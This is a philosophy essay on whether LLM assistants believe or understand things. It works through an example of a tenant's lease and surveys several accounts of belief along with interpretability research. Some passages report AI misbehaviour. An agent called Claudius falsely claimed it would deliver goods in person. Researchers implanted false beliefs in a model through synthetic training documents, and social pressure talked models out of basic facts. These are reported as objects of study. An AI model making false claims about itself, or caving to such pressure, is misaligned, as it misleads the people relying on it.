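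In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, also starts from how people use the words and reaches a conclusion closer to the flatmate's. He imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She gets the same answer from BOT, a question-answering system based on an LLM, and might say that both of them knew. Shanahan thinks this is harmless as a casual remark, like saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park. But Bob knows that Alice is asking and what she wants to find out, and he could look at a map, ask someone or argue the point. The model inside BOT predicts which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing any fact about a star, and he holds that knowing which word tends to follow "the country to the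 south of Rwanda is" is likewise different from knowing where Burundi is.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his claim that LLMs don't literally have beliefs is about the use of words, in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein, though many readers took it for a theory of belief. He means that it isn't always appropriate to apply the word "belief" to what an LLM produces, even where it would be appropriate if a person had said the same thing. The word has an "original home" in the lives of people and other animals, who find things out and change what they do as a result. In his example, a person can go over to a pot, look in to see whether it is full of water and report back, but a simple chatbot can't.

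Shanahan therefore ranks systems by how close they come to that home. The bare model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, ranks lowest. The simple chatbot ranks above it, followed by systems that take in images, those that can fetch web pages or run code, and finally those that control a robot or a figure in a virtual world. The need for caveats "gradually lessens" on the way up. He was stricter in 2022, when he discussed SayCan, a robot that used an LLM to choose household actions. He advised as much caution about such systems as about those without bodies, because the robot used so little language and had learned it so differently from a human. The assistant that read the tenant's pasted lease is near the bottom of his ranking. One that could open her bank account, see that the payment hadn't gone out and revise its advice would be some way above it, and many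 assistants can now do things like this.

People can extend a word to new kinds of things, however, without making a mistake. They said that birds and insects fly long before there were aeroplanes, and nobody now adds a caveat when saying that an aeroplane flies. Shanahan can reply that caveats are still useful for "belief", because someone who hears that BOT believes something may expect it to check whether it is right, or to care. That seems true of the simple systems he had in mind. The reply also makes his advice depend on what listeners currently expect, and those expectations may change faster than the machines do.

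Cappelen and Dever disagree with Shanahan about how much of the everyday practice must be present before a word like "believe" applies. Cappelen and Dever think a conversation is enough, while Shanahan also requires the looking and checking that surround human conversation. Both sides can cite ordinary usage, so appealing to everyday practice won't settle the dispute until someone says which parts of the practice matter.

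### What would defeat the attribution

A more cautious proposal starts from everyday practice but allows evidence to overturn it. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, think it reasonable to attribute mental states to something that appears to have them until there is special reason to think the appearances misleading. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who said that we could infer that a lifelong pen-pal had a mind without ever having seen him, and that it would be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine pen-pal just because it was a machine.

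One kind of defeater is a failure to generalise. Suppose a student does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on everybody else's. He may have cheated or memorised the tutor's questions, and understanding is no longer the best explanation of his marks. Likewise, if the tenant's assistant gave 1 March only for her original wording and random dates for every other wording, the brother should give up his claim. But a single failure may have another explanation. LLMs have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception, since the model receives the word in chunks rather than as separate letters. People also make odd mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, though they know it was Noah. Perhaps the assistant answered 15 March because "security money"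 suggested some other payment, as it might to a hurried reader.

A system's causal history can also defeat the claim that it believes something. People often say that an LLM doesn't believe anything because it is only predicting the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this rules out belief only if the two explanations compete and next-word prediction is the better one. Often they don't compete. The tenant's neurons explain why she paid her deposit, and so does her belief that it was due. Similarly, a system may need to reason to predict the word after "Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Next-word prediction also explains every possible output equally well, so it doesn't help forecast what a model will get right.

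The history of a system's words does sometimes compete with a psychological explanation of them. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), an article in *Frontiers in Psychology*, separates two arguments that are easy to confuse. A description of how a system works doesn't exclude a psychological description of it, because any complex information processor has several levels of description. But an account of how the system came to produce certain words can make a psychological explanation of those words unnecessary. Human writing is full of reports of feelings, so a model trained on it will produce such reports whether or not it feels anything. The article also describes Claudius, an instance of Anthropic's Claude that was running a small vending business and announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". Claudius had no body to dress, and its false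 claim weakens the value of whatever else such systems say about themselves.

Some critics argue that the causal history of LLMs rules out any understanding of language, because understanding requires a history of sharing thoughts with listeners, which no LLM has had. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent what readers think while learning to predict text, and that the critics haven't shown such a history to be necessary. The critics do bear the burden of proof if it was reasonable to attribute understanding to begin with, but the flatmate will not grant that it was.

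The defeaters are a problem for anyone who hopes to do without a theory. To decide whether 15 March counts against belief, we need to know how consistent a believer has to be. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. On a demanding account, beliefs must cause discomfort when evidence goes against them, so the assistant probably has no beliefs. On a permissive account, even a chess computer has them. In everyday practice we tolerate a good deal of inconsistency in people, but we have rarely had to decide how much of that tolerance applies to believers in general and how much only to human beings.

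### Meaning it and being right

Everyday talk supports this view only if people mean it literally when they say that an assistant believes something. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls an attribution unironic if the speaker would, when asked, stand by it as a literal claim, and ironic if she would not, as with remarks about characters in a novel. Cappelen and Dever use the widespread talk about LLMs as evidence of what people judge, so they need it to be unironic. Many users may not know which kind of remark they are making.

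The case of scientists is clearer. Researchers who test LLMs often report how confident a model is that something is true. Keeling and Street, who also worked on *Deflating Deflationism*, argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) that these reports are generally literal. The reports look like statements of fact, and researchers support them with measurements. They can't be shorthand for the probability of the next word, because they are about things like who directed *Fight Club*. The researchers also want more than useful numbers. Many say they want to train honest systems, and they worry that a model might imitate a well-calibrated person, someone who is right about 80 per cent of the time when she says she is 80 per cent sure. That worry makes sense only if they think the model could have a confidence of its own that the imitation fails to report.

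A claim meant literally can still be false. Eighteenth-century chemists meant what they said about phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off, but it didn't exist. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that LLMs have degrees of confidence, but they find the evidence inconclusive. If LLMs have none, the scientists' reports are all false. Other researchers have trained small separate networks to tell, better than chance, from a model's internal activity whether a sentence it is processing is true. This shows that the model contains information about truth, but not that it holds beliefs, since a state could carry that information without playing the part that beliefs play.

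If AI systems do have degrees of confidence, the usual measurements may still miss them. One method is to ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers. If the assistant answers "1 March" 95 times, the researcher infers that it is about 95 per cent confident. But the count depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. The network gives each possible next token a score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature, raises the number *e* to the power of each result, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the only possible tokens are "1" and "15", and "1" scores two points higher. The program picks "1" about 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 98 per cent at 0.5, and 73 per cent at 2. The network is the same in all three cases, so the three figures can't all be its confidence.

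Keeling and Street suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, typically 1, and from all the tokens, including the unlikely ones. This removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that the spread of answers reflects confidence in a date. Asking the model how sure it is has a similar problem, because chance partly determines the figure it reports. Using the probability of "yes" is problematic for other reasons: "sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, "probably" means something weaker, and the figures shift when someone rewords the question.

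The paradigm case argument was supposed to show that sincere and standard use guarantees that some of the claims are true. Keeling and Street's case shows that this guarantee depends heavily on what a claim commits the speaker to. The scientists use "confidence" in a strong sense, to mean an inner state of the same kind as a person's that helps cause what the system does. The brother may be committing himself to less when he says that the assistant believes the deposit is due on 1 March.

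We could also keep talking this way without taking the talk as literally true. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls this the mere roleplay view, on which an assistant is like a character in a play. We predict what it will say by treating it as a helpful person with beliefs, without supposing that it has any. The article objects that a character makes sense because a real actor with real intentions is playing it, and that this view removes the actor. It concedes that a model could combine pieces of human writing into something that resembles a person, but doubts that this explains assistants that keep a stable personality, take in new information and work with other systems. Further training could perhaps explain the stable personality without any beliefs. The objection is stronger when an assistant finds and fixes an error in its own plan, which is harder to explain that way.

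### Which words practice can extend

Grzankowski and colleagues are willing to attribute belief, desire and knowledge to LLMs, but not consciousness. On some plausible accounts, a system needs little to have the first three. According to one such account, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, to believe something is to have an internal state with that content that plays the usual causal role of a belief. Consciousness requires subjective experience, and many theorists think this takes a degree of integration, emotional sensitivity and self-awareness that present systems lack. So the brother could be entitled to say that the assistant believes the deposit is due in March, but not that it feels anything about it.

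The line between belief and feeling doesn't come from everyday practice, though. Some users attribute feelings to their assistants as readily as beliefs. If their attributions of belief deserve weight because they are common and natural, equally common and natural attributions of feeling deserve some weight too. Grzankowski and colleagues discount the attributions of feeling on theoretical grounds. They give everyday practice a more limited role, which they illustrate with plants. Biologists have taught people that kelp isn't a plant, but the everyday word "plant" still guided biologists to the large group of all green plants rather than a smaller group within it. Similarly, if people readily say that LLMs have beliefs, scientists studying belief should look for a kind of state broad enough to include whatever prompts people to say so, though there may be no such kind.

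Grzankowski and colleagues also admit that Fodor's account may be false of human belief. They say that an LLM that met its conditions would then have "F-belief", a leaner state that is still genuinely mental. The flatmate's best reply is to agree that the assistant has an F-belief about the deposit but still deny that it believes anything. To answer her, they would have to show that F-belief is close enough to what people ordinarily mean by "belief", which requires an account of belief as well as a record of how people talk.

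*Three frameworks for AI mentality* finds a more promising line within everyday usage itself. It distinguishes shallow concepts, which apply to anything that behaves in the right way, from deep ones, which also depend on how the behaviour comes about. Some people report having no mental images and yet do well at tasks that most of us perform by picturing an object and turning it round. We say that they manage without imagery, rather than that they have an unusual kind, which shows that "mental imagery" is a fairly deep concept. "Swim" is deeper than "fly", since we say that planes fly but not that submarines swim. To find out how deep a word is, we can tell people how a performance came about and see whether they withdraw the word. Shanahan had much the same test in mind in 2022 when he explained that, by asking whether a system "really" has some feature, he meant asking whether we would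 still want to use the word once we knew more about the system.

By this test "believe" looks fairly shallow. We say that a friend believes eating meat is wrong because of what she eats and campaigns for, and learning something about her neurons wouldn't make us take it back. "Understand" may be deeper, since we stop saying that a pupil understands when we learn that they got every answer right by memorising the answer sheet. The brother would then have a stronger case about the deposit than about the lease. But the friend is human, and nobody has ever had to decide whether "believe" would still apply to something that behaved as she does but was different in every other way.

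The article proposes that LLMs may be minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions and perhaps little else. It distinguishes them from chess computers, which are also easier to predict if we say that they want to win. It argues that a chess computer's "beliefs" are confined to one game, whereas an LLM's cover nearly everything people write about and combine to produce new conclusions. The article suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including responsiveness to evidence and how freely a state combines with others in reasoning. The assistant's state about the deposit would score well on some of these and badly on others, and it would usually vanish at the end of the conversation. Ordinary usage partly allows for this, since people already speak of half-believing something, but it has no settled way of combining these scores to decide whether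 the assistant believed that the deposit was due on 1 March.

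## The view that "belief" needs a theory

Speakers have no settled way of combining these scores because they have hardly ever needed one. The brother learned the word "believe" from talk about people, and occasionally about dogs or cats. In people, the things that might make someone a believer nearly always occur together. A tenant who believes that her deposit is due on 1 March says so when asked, works out that 3 March would be late, and pays on time. She would be alarmed to wake up on 2 March without having paid, and her brain presumably holds some trace of the date. The assistant gives the right answer and works out some of the consequences, but it pays nothing and may feel nothing, and the conversation doesn't reveal what it has stored.

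Some philosophers conclude that we can't tell from how people have used the word "belief" whether it applies to an AI assistant, because that usage fits several accounts of belief, and only some of them imply that the assistant has beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever tried to avoid choosing an account of belief by arguing that reliable answers show knowledge and that knowledge implies belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, consider an argument of this form and find it too simple. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the dictionary and the snow only carry information we can use and don't know anything. Speakers don't need a theory to see this about snow. The assistant is a harder case because it resembles the dictionary in some respects and the tenant in others. Deciding whether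 it knows anything therefore requires an account of what the tenant has that the dictionary lacks.

### Defining belief by its role

The American philosopher David Lewis found a way to build such an account from things everybody knows. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he compared words for mental states to the letters in a detective's reconstruction of a crime. Suppose the detective says that X copied the key, Y kept watch, and X paid Y afterwards. He doesn't know who they are, but his story specifies what someone must have done to be X. If the gardener copied the key and paid the cook for keeping watch, X is the gardener.

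Lewis starts by collecting platitudes about mental states, which are things that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A full list would be very long, but four examples are enough to show the method. In these, *p* and *q* stand for any claims and *A* for any action:

1. Reading *p* in a trusted document tends to cause a belief that *p*.
2. A belief that *p* and a belief that if *p* then *q* tend to cause a belief that *q*.
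3. A desire for *q* and a belief that doing *A* would bring about *q* tend to cause a person to do *A*.
4. A belief that *p* and a desire to answer truthfully tend to cause a person to say yes when someone asks whether *p*.

He then joins the platitudes into one long sentence, which we can write as T(belief, desire), and replaces the mental terms with variables. "Belief" becomes *x* and "desire" becomes *y* wherever they occur. ("Trusted" is a mental term too, and a complete version would give it a variable of its own.) Finally, he adds that something fits the variables:

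∃x ∃y T(x, y)

This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. It means that there are two kinds of state, *x* and *y*, which are related to each other, and to reading, speaking and acting, in all the ways on the list. With an arrow for "tends to cause" and *x(p)* for a state of kind *x* with the content *p*, the second platitude has become *x(p)* + *x(if p then q)* → *x(q)*. No mental word remains in it, so the definition of belief isn't circular:

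belief = the *x* for which there is a *y* such that T(x, y)

Perhaps no state makes every platitude about belief true. Lewis was willing to accept one that makes most of them true, so on his view belief is whatever state best fills the role, provided it fits well enough. He also allowed that one kind of state might fill a mental role in people and a quite different kind in Martians, which leaves open the possibility that machines have beliefs.

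On this method, ordinary speakers supply the platitudes that describe the role of belief, but investigators have to discover whether anything in the assistant fills that role. The assistant seems to satisfy the first two platitudes, since it picked up a date from the lease and drew a conclusion about late payment. The other two also require a desire. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Krzysztof Posłajko borrows an example from Crispin Wright that shows why Lewis had to define belief and desire together. Someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may plunge in because he likes cold water. We can't predict which he will do until we know what he wants. So if nothing in the assistant fills the role of desire, nothing in it fully fills the role of belief either. Training makes the assistant tend to give helpful answers, but it is debatable whether this amounts to a desire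 to help.

Lewis's method therefore narrows the dispute but does not end it. The brother and the flatmate could accept every platitude on the list and still disagree about how many the assistant can fail to satisfy and still count as having beliefs, or about what sort of thing can fill the role the platitudes describe.

### What could fill it

The most literal answer is that a belief is a stored internal representation that reasoning and action can draw on, such as a record of the date. Jerry Fodor thought of such records as sentences in an inner language, "mentalese". The account explains how one belief can have many effects. If the assistant had a single record of the date, that record could have produced both the first answer and the warning about 3 March.

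Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, objects that this approach creates false puzzles, such as how many beliefs a person has stored. The tenant believes that the deposit isn't due on 2 April and that it isn't due on 3 April, but it would be odd if she had a separate record for each day of the year. A defender can say that she stores only the due date and works out the rest when she needs to. But then either she didn't believe the rest until she worked it out, or some beliefs are not stored records.

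Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that something has a belief, whatever is inside it, if we can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as a rational being with that belief. Smolin and his co-author, the computer scientist Bryan Wilder, designed their test with this view in mind. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient needed a test for kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was the hidden werewolf, and which way a social science experiment would come out. For each case, they asked for three probability judgements and thirteen decisions, such as whether to accept a bet at stated odds.

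They then tried to explain all sixteen responses with one number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. A single number can encode any pattern of behaviour if nothing restricts how it is read, so they required each decision to depend on *z* in a simple way:

log-odds of choosing to act = α + β × log-odds of *z*, with β greater than 0

The log-odds of a probability is the logarithm of that probability divided by one minus it. Under the formula, the more strongly a model believes that a player is the werewolf, the more likely it is to act on that possibility. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from the stated probabilities and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often these ranked two cases in the right order, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and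 0.95, while weaker models did much worse and also reacted to irrelevant differences in wording. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking whenever the chance of winning is above a third, and the same threshold applies if missing a werewolf is twice as bad as making a false accusation. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the problem was presented as a bet, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

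This is good evidence that capable models behave coherently when facing a single yes-or-no uncertainty, though Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all of it and still deny that the models believe anything. They also tested whether beliefs belong to a network or to a particular conversation. Two models reasoned five separate times about the same case and gave several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in their estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A belief about the tenant's deposit would therefore belong at least partly to her conversation. The brother can't use this to excuse the answer of 15 March, because it came in the same conversation as the answer of 1 March.

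Schwitzgebel's account of belief also ignores internal structure, but it includes experience. In his example, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. These dispositions constitute the belief rather than indicate some further state, much as being disposed to talk to strangers and enjoy parties is part of being an extravert. They all hold only if nothing interferes. For example, someone with this belief may keep quiet to spare a friend's feelings.

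Schwitzgebel's best argument is about two friends, Trina and Jordan, who act, feel and reason in the same ways about dungarees but have very different internal architectures. We could say that Trina "believes" dungarees are hideous and that Jordan only "schmelieves" it. But we would then want a third word for what the two have in common, and we would use it nearly all the time, because when we ask what friends believe we want to know how they will act and feel. Schwitzgebel thinks this third word captures what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along. The argument is persuasive about which concept we would want, but it is weaker evidence about which one we have, as he concedes by adding "or should have meant".

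Schwitzgebel thinks experience counts towards belief, so a system without any could at best be an in-between case of a believer. For practical talk about machines, he uses a separate concept, "belief*", which leaves experience out. The behaviour also has to be robust. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and it answered iron and then cobalt in a single reply. He thought models of that time had no stable view on such matters, though they were very stable on facts like the capital of France.

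A model's answers can be unstable even on well-established facts. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 to give up five well-established claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They used social pressure and general sceptical arguments, but offered no evidence against the claims themselves. Some of the earlier models accepted that Barcelona was the capital after agreeing that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. Some newer models held out longer, but none of the five claims held up in every conversation. Finding one way to make models give up a claim doesn't show how often they do so, and people also change their minds about ordinary matters. A tenant would give up her belief about the deposit as soon as the landlord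 told her she had misread the lease, though she probably wouldn't stop believing that Madrid is the capital of Spain to show that she trusted a friend.

Posłajko also judges believers by their dispositions, but he requires more dispositions than Schwitzgebel does. He imagines a robot, "basically a mix of a chatbot and a Roomba", that answers questions, argues for its answers and uses them to reach fixed goals. He is inclined to deny that it believes anything, because it has no plans or motivations of its own. By this standard, a perfect record on the lease would not be enough for belief.

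### Answering to the truth

Hofweber and colleagues add the requirement that a state counts as a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. A state might fail this requirement even if it represented the world accurately and guided every answer. Different mental states are held to different standards. If someone imagines that he is head chef at a French restaurant, it doesn't matter that he isn't, but if he believes it, his belief is defective simply because it is false, however much it helps his confidence in the kitchen.

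Hofweber and colleagues argue that while a model is only learning to predict text, the only standard for its internal states is whether they help it assign the right probabilities to the next token. The model might build a picture of the world because that helps with prediction, but if a simpler, false picture helped more, nothing would be wrong with it. On this view, a model with no further training therefore has no beliefs.

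Assistants usually have further training. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and engineers adjust the network to earn higher ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the internal states are for, and the states can then be beliefs. A camera might have the same effect by making the states respond to what is in front of it. So might training on texts that somebody selected because they were true, but it wouldn't be enough for the texts to be true by accident.

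The argument about the bare model may prove too much. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and accurate representations were useful only as a means to that, yet nobody concludes that our ancestors believed nothing. A defender could say that truth became the standard for human belief in some other way, perhaps because people criticise each other for saying false things, but people criticise assistants for that too. Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise a different difficulty, which is that raters reward what they think is true, and this may not connect the model closely enough to the truth.

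The requirement also makes belief depend on a system's history in a way that Schwitzgebel would reject. Suppose two companies trained identical networks on the same true texts, one because it wanted true texts and the other because they were cheap. The networks would give the same answers for the same internal reasons, but Hofweber and colleagues would have grounds to say that only the first company's network had beliefs.

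For models that meet the requirement, they propose a measure of how strongly the model believes a claim. They ask whether the claim is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways in which the model might agree, and divide by the total for agreeing and disagreeing:

strength of belief in *p* = agree / (agree + disagree)

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to ways of agreeing that the deposit is due on 1 March, 0.2 to ways of disagreeing and 0.2 to evasive answers, the strength of its belief is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, leaving out the evasive answers. Counting "sure" and "absolutely" along with "yes" deals with one of the problems that Keeling and Street found. The figure can still change when someone rewords the question, and Hofweber and colleagues say that the method won't work for a model that has learned to lie.

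### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Of these accounts, the stored-representation theory depends most on what is inside the machine, which researchers have begun to study. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give a model false beliefs and then tested how deep those beliefs were. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including the claim that cakes bake best at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. They did this by stating the claim in the model's instructions, editing the network directly, or training it on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and had a second model argue with it over four turns.

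Models given the claim only in their instructions used it in such tasks but often abandoned it under challenge. Models trained on the documents usually kept it and argued back, unless it contradicted something very basic. The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with probes, small classifiers trained to separate true from false general knowledge. The probes mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims came from instructions or documents. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, the researchers used new probes to look for any difference between the implanted falsehoods and true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about somewhat earlier events.

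A model trained on documents containing a false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This behaviour is especially hard to explain with any simple account of belief. Slocum and colleagues also warn that a probe might detect a difference unrelated to disbelief, such as the many words for surprise in the invented documents.

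The assistant got its date from a pasted lease, so it is most like the models that were given a claim in their instructions. Those models tended to abandon the claim when challenged, but the assistant may not, because three of the four kinds of claim in the study contradicted something the model had already learned, and nothing in the assistant's training contradicted the tenant's date.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal states guide its answers, which a probe alone can't show. They gave models prompts that contradicted what the models had learned, such as one citing the BBC for the claim that the capital of France is New York. As a model reasoned, they copied its internal state at each step and layer into a separate run, where the model had to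 describe what the state was about. They measured the strength of a "belief" in an answer as the share of these states whose description named that answer. For example, if a model took 100 steps through 80 layers and Paris was named for 800 of the 8,000 states, Paris would score 0.1. Llama-3 70B and Google's Gemma-3 27B tended to give the answer with the higher score. By strengthening one answer inside the network, the researchers got the model to give it between 66.7 and 85.4 per cent of the time.

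These representations affect what the model says. It is less clear that they are beliefs, because representing Paris is not the same as representing that Paris is the capital of France. Some of the prompts also told the model to treat whatever the user said as authoritative. A person who followed that instruction would be thinking of New York and would say "New York" without believing it.

Other researchers have found states that carry information about truth but don't control the answer. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a probe could tell true from false with an accuracy of 0.77 in Minerva-7B, a fairly small model. On 25 prompts where the model suppressed the true answer, removing the pattern that the probe relied on never restored that answer. Removing a different pattern, connected with the false answer, restored it in 11. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*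 (2026) describes similar interventions on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Using patterns specific to one kind of truth mostly made its answers more truthful, whereas using a general pattern for truth made them worse. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) adds that probes transfer much less well to new tasks that need a few steps of computation, as the tenant's question about late payment did.

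Nobody has found a general store of beliefs in these networks in which each item the model treats as true is marked. Representationalists don't need such a store, since people may not have one either, but they need states that both carry a definite content and control behaviour in a wide range of situations. So far, researchers have tended to find one of these properties without clear evidence of the other.

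### Four verdicts on the lease

The accounts differ on whether the assistant believed, when it first answered, that the deposit was due on 1 March.

| Account | Verdict | Deciding fact | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored representation | Yes, if one record of the date lay behind both correct answers | What the network represented and which answers it drew on | Researchers can detect and sometimes steer such states in other tasks, but the tenant has only the conversation |
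| Interpretationism | Probably yes, if 15 March was a rare slip | How well the belief predicts answers to many rewordings | Two answers fit and one doesn't; Smolin and Wilder found capable models predictable in three other domains |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositional view | In between at best, if the assistant has no experiences | Whether it robustly acts, reasons and feels as a believer would | Its behaviour is mixed, and there is no agreed test for experience |
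| Truth as the standard | Possibly yes for the finished assistant, no for the model before further training | Whether training gave its states the job of being true | Companies often train for truthfulness, but raters can reward only what seems true to them |

The wrong answer of 15 March counts against belief on three of the accounts, for different reasons. A representationalist would take it to suggest that the rewording did not retrieve the record, or that there was no record. An interpretationist would count it as a failed prediction, and Schwitzgebel would count it as a gap in the pattern of dispositions. It hardly matters on Hofweber and colleagues' account, because a state can be subject to the standard of truth and still be false. The brother and the flatmate could collect all the evidence in the last column and still disagree, unless the meaning of "believe" already fits one of the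 rows better than the others.

### Whether the everyday concept contains a theory

Posłajko thinks it favours something close to the first row. In his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), he argued that ordinary speakers take beliefs to be inner causes of behaviour. His main evidence is how they use the word "because". They say that a driver turned left because he believed the other road was closed, much as they say that a pipe burst because the water in it froze. They also seem to think of beliefs as stored in the mind until the right circumstances activate them. Posłajko doubts that such states exist, so he concludes that people are partly mistaken about what beliefs are.

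Schwitzgebel replies that "because" is no evidence for this. A glass can break because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition to break rather than a separate thing inside the glass. Komorowska-Mach reports in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* that Devin Curry goes further. He argues that when people explain someone's action by a belief, they give her reason for it and put it in the context of her character, and don't mean to describe a mechanism.

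Joanna Komorowska-Mach takes a position between them. She agrees with Posłajko that people think something in the mind causes behaviour, but denies that they think of separate beliefs as the causes. People say that branches break because it is windy without supposing that an object called windiness breaks them. "Windy" is partly a placeholder for whatever does. She thinks "belief" works the same way, and that this is why people readily apply it to moths and LLMs. People can read each other's intentions before they can talk, and infants of about twelve months already interpret actions as means to an end. Language later divides this understanding into nouns and clauses, which philosophers mistake for a theory. She points out that people never ask how many beliefs someone has about a thing, as they might if they thought of beliefs as separate items. She suspects that most speakers have no view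 about what beliefs are until a philosopher presses them.

In his reply, Posłajko admits that "because" has other uses and that there is no quick argument for either side. He still prefers the causal reading because it is simpler, since it lets "because" work the same way in talk about minds as it does elsewhere. One critic's counterexample was that seven is prime because only one and seven divide it. Posłajko answers that this explanation holds a priori, whereas the connection between a belief and an action is contingent. This is a fair answer about seven, but it doesn't help with the glass, since it is also contingent that a fragile glass breaks. In response to Komorowska-Mach, he grants that people may not treat beliefs as objects, but maintains that the way they talk commits them to stored states. Another critic, Annemarie Kalis, cited anthropological work on communities that seem to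 manage without the causal picture, and he concedes that it may be peculiar to Western cultures.

Lewis assumes Posłajko's view that beliefs are inner causes without arguing for it, because every platitude on his list is about one thing tending to cause another. Schwitzgebel can use the same method with weaker platitudes, on which a belief consists in tendencies to speak, infer and feel. Collecting platitudes therefore doesn't settle whether beliefs are inner causes, because the answer depends on how we word the platitudes.

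Posłajko's most useful suggestion is that the concept of belief has two parts. People decide whether someone has a belief by superficial criteria, mainly how she acts and what she says. They then tend to infer that a deeper state inside her makes her act and speak that way. Schwitzgebel thinks the everyday concept contains conflicting strands, one deep and one superficial, and that philosophers can make it precise in either direction for practical reasons. He notes that the superficial strand is clearest when people consider imaginary cases where the usual inner structure is different or missing.

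Those imaginary cases are better evidence about machines than "because" sentences are. When people say that the driver turned left because of what he believed, they are talking about a human being, and they have no reason to ask whether "believed" would still apply if he had no stored record of the closed road. A pollster could ask people whether the word applies to a machine that answers and reasons as a believer would but has no single record of the date. If most people still used the word, the brother could be right that the assistant believed the deposit was due on 1 March, even if he was wrong to suppose that it had the date stored somewhere.

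## The view that "understanding" needs a theory

Even if that poll supported the brother's claim about belief, it would leave open his other claim, that the assistant understands the lease tolerably well. How firmly people believe something depends on how sure they are, but understanding a lease tolerably well means grasping a fair amount of it. A tenant can therefore be completely sure about a lease she has barely understood.

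The standard also depends on who is being judged, as the philosopher Stokhof (2025) points out in *On Travelling Concepts*. We say that a child understands something well for a four-year-old, and we expect more of a mathematics professor than of a high-school pupil before saying that either understands calculus. The brother may be comparing the assistant with a hurried tenant, while a housing lawyer would compare it with a colleague.

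People also understand many kinds of things, including words, people, theories, and why something happened. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues therefore treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask anyone who makes a claim about it to specify both. When the tenant wrote "security money" and got the wrong date, the assistant may have failed to understand her phrase, the lease, or both. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a dispute of this sort. In a standard puzzle, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and falsely believes it contains chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, which had passed the original version, often answered as if the person couldn't see the popcorn. He concluded that such models probably can't track what people believe. Other researchers later traced many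 of these errors to ignorance about transparent bags, and the models often answered correctly when the puzzle stated what the person could see.

Finally, "understand" is a word of praise. A teacher who says that a pupil has understood is reporting a success, while someone who says that the tenant believes her deposit is due is not praising her. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) connects the value of understanding with trust and with passing knowledge on. The element of praise makes people's verdicts about cases harder to interpret. Someone who thinks AI companies already get too much credit may refuse to say "understands" for that reason, and a pollster would then learn little from her answer about what the word covers.

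### Abilities, dependence and internal models

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, imagine a doctor who consults an AI model about a perplexing case and has to decide how far to trust its diagnosis. A score of 95 per cent on a medical benchmark won't settle this, since the model may have relied on shortcuts that fail in unusual cases. She could look at its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what causes the disease, which she is still trying to find out. So she has to ask how the model reached its answer. Queloz and Beckmann argue that every useful question she could ask corresponds to some philosophical account of understanding, even if she never uses the word "understanding".

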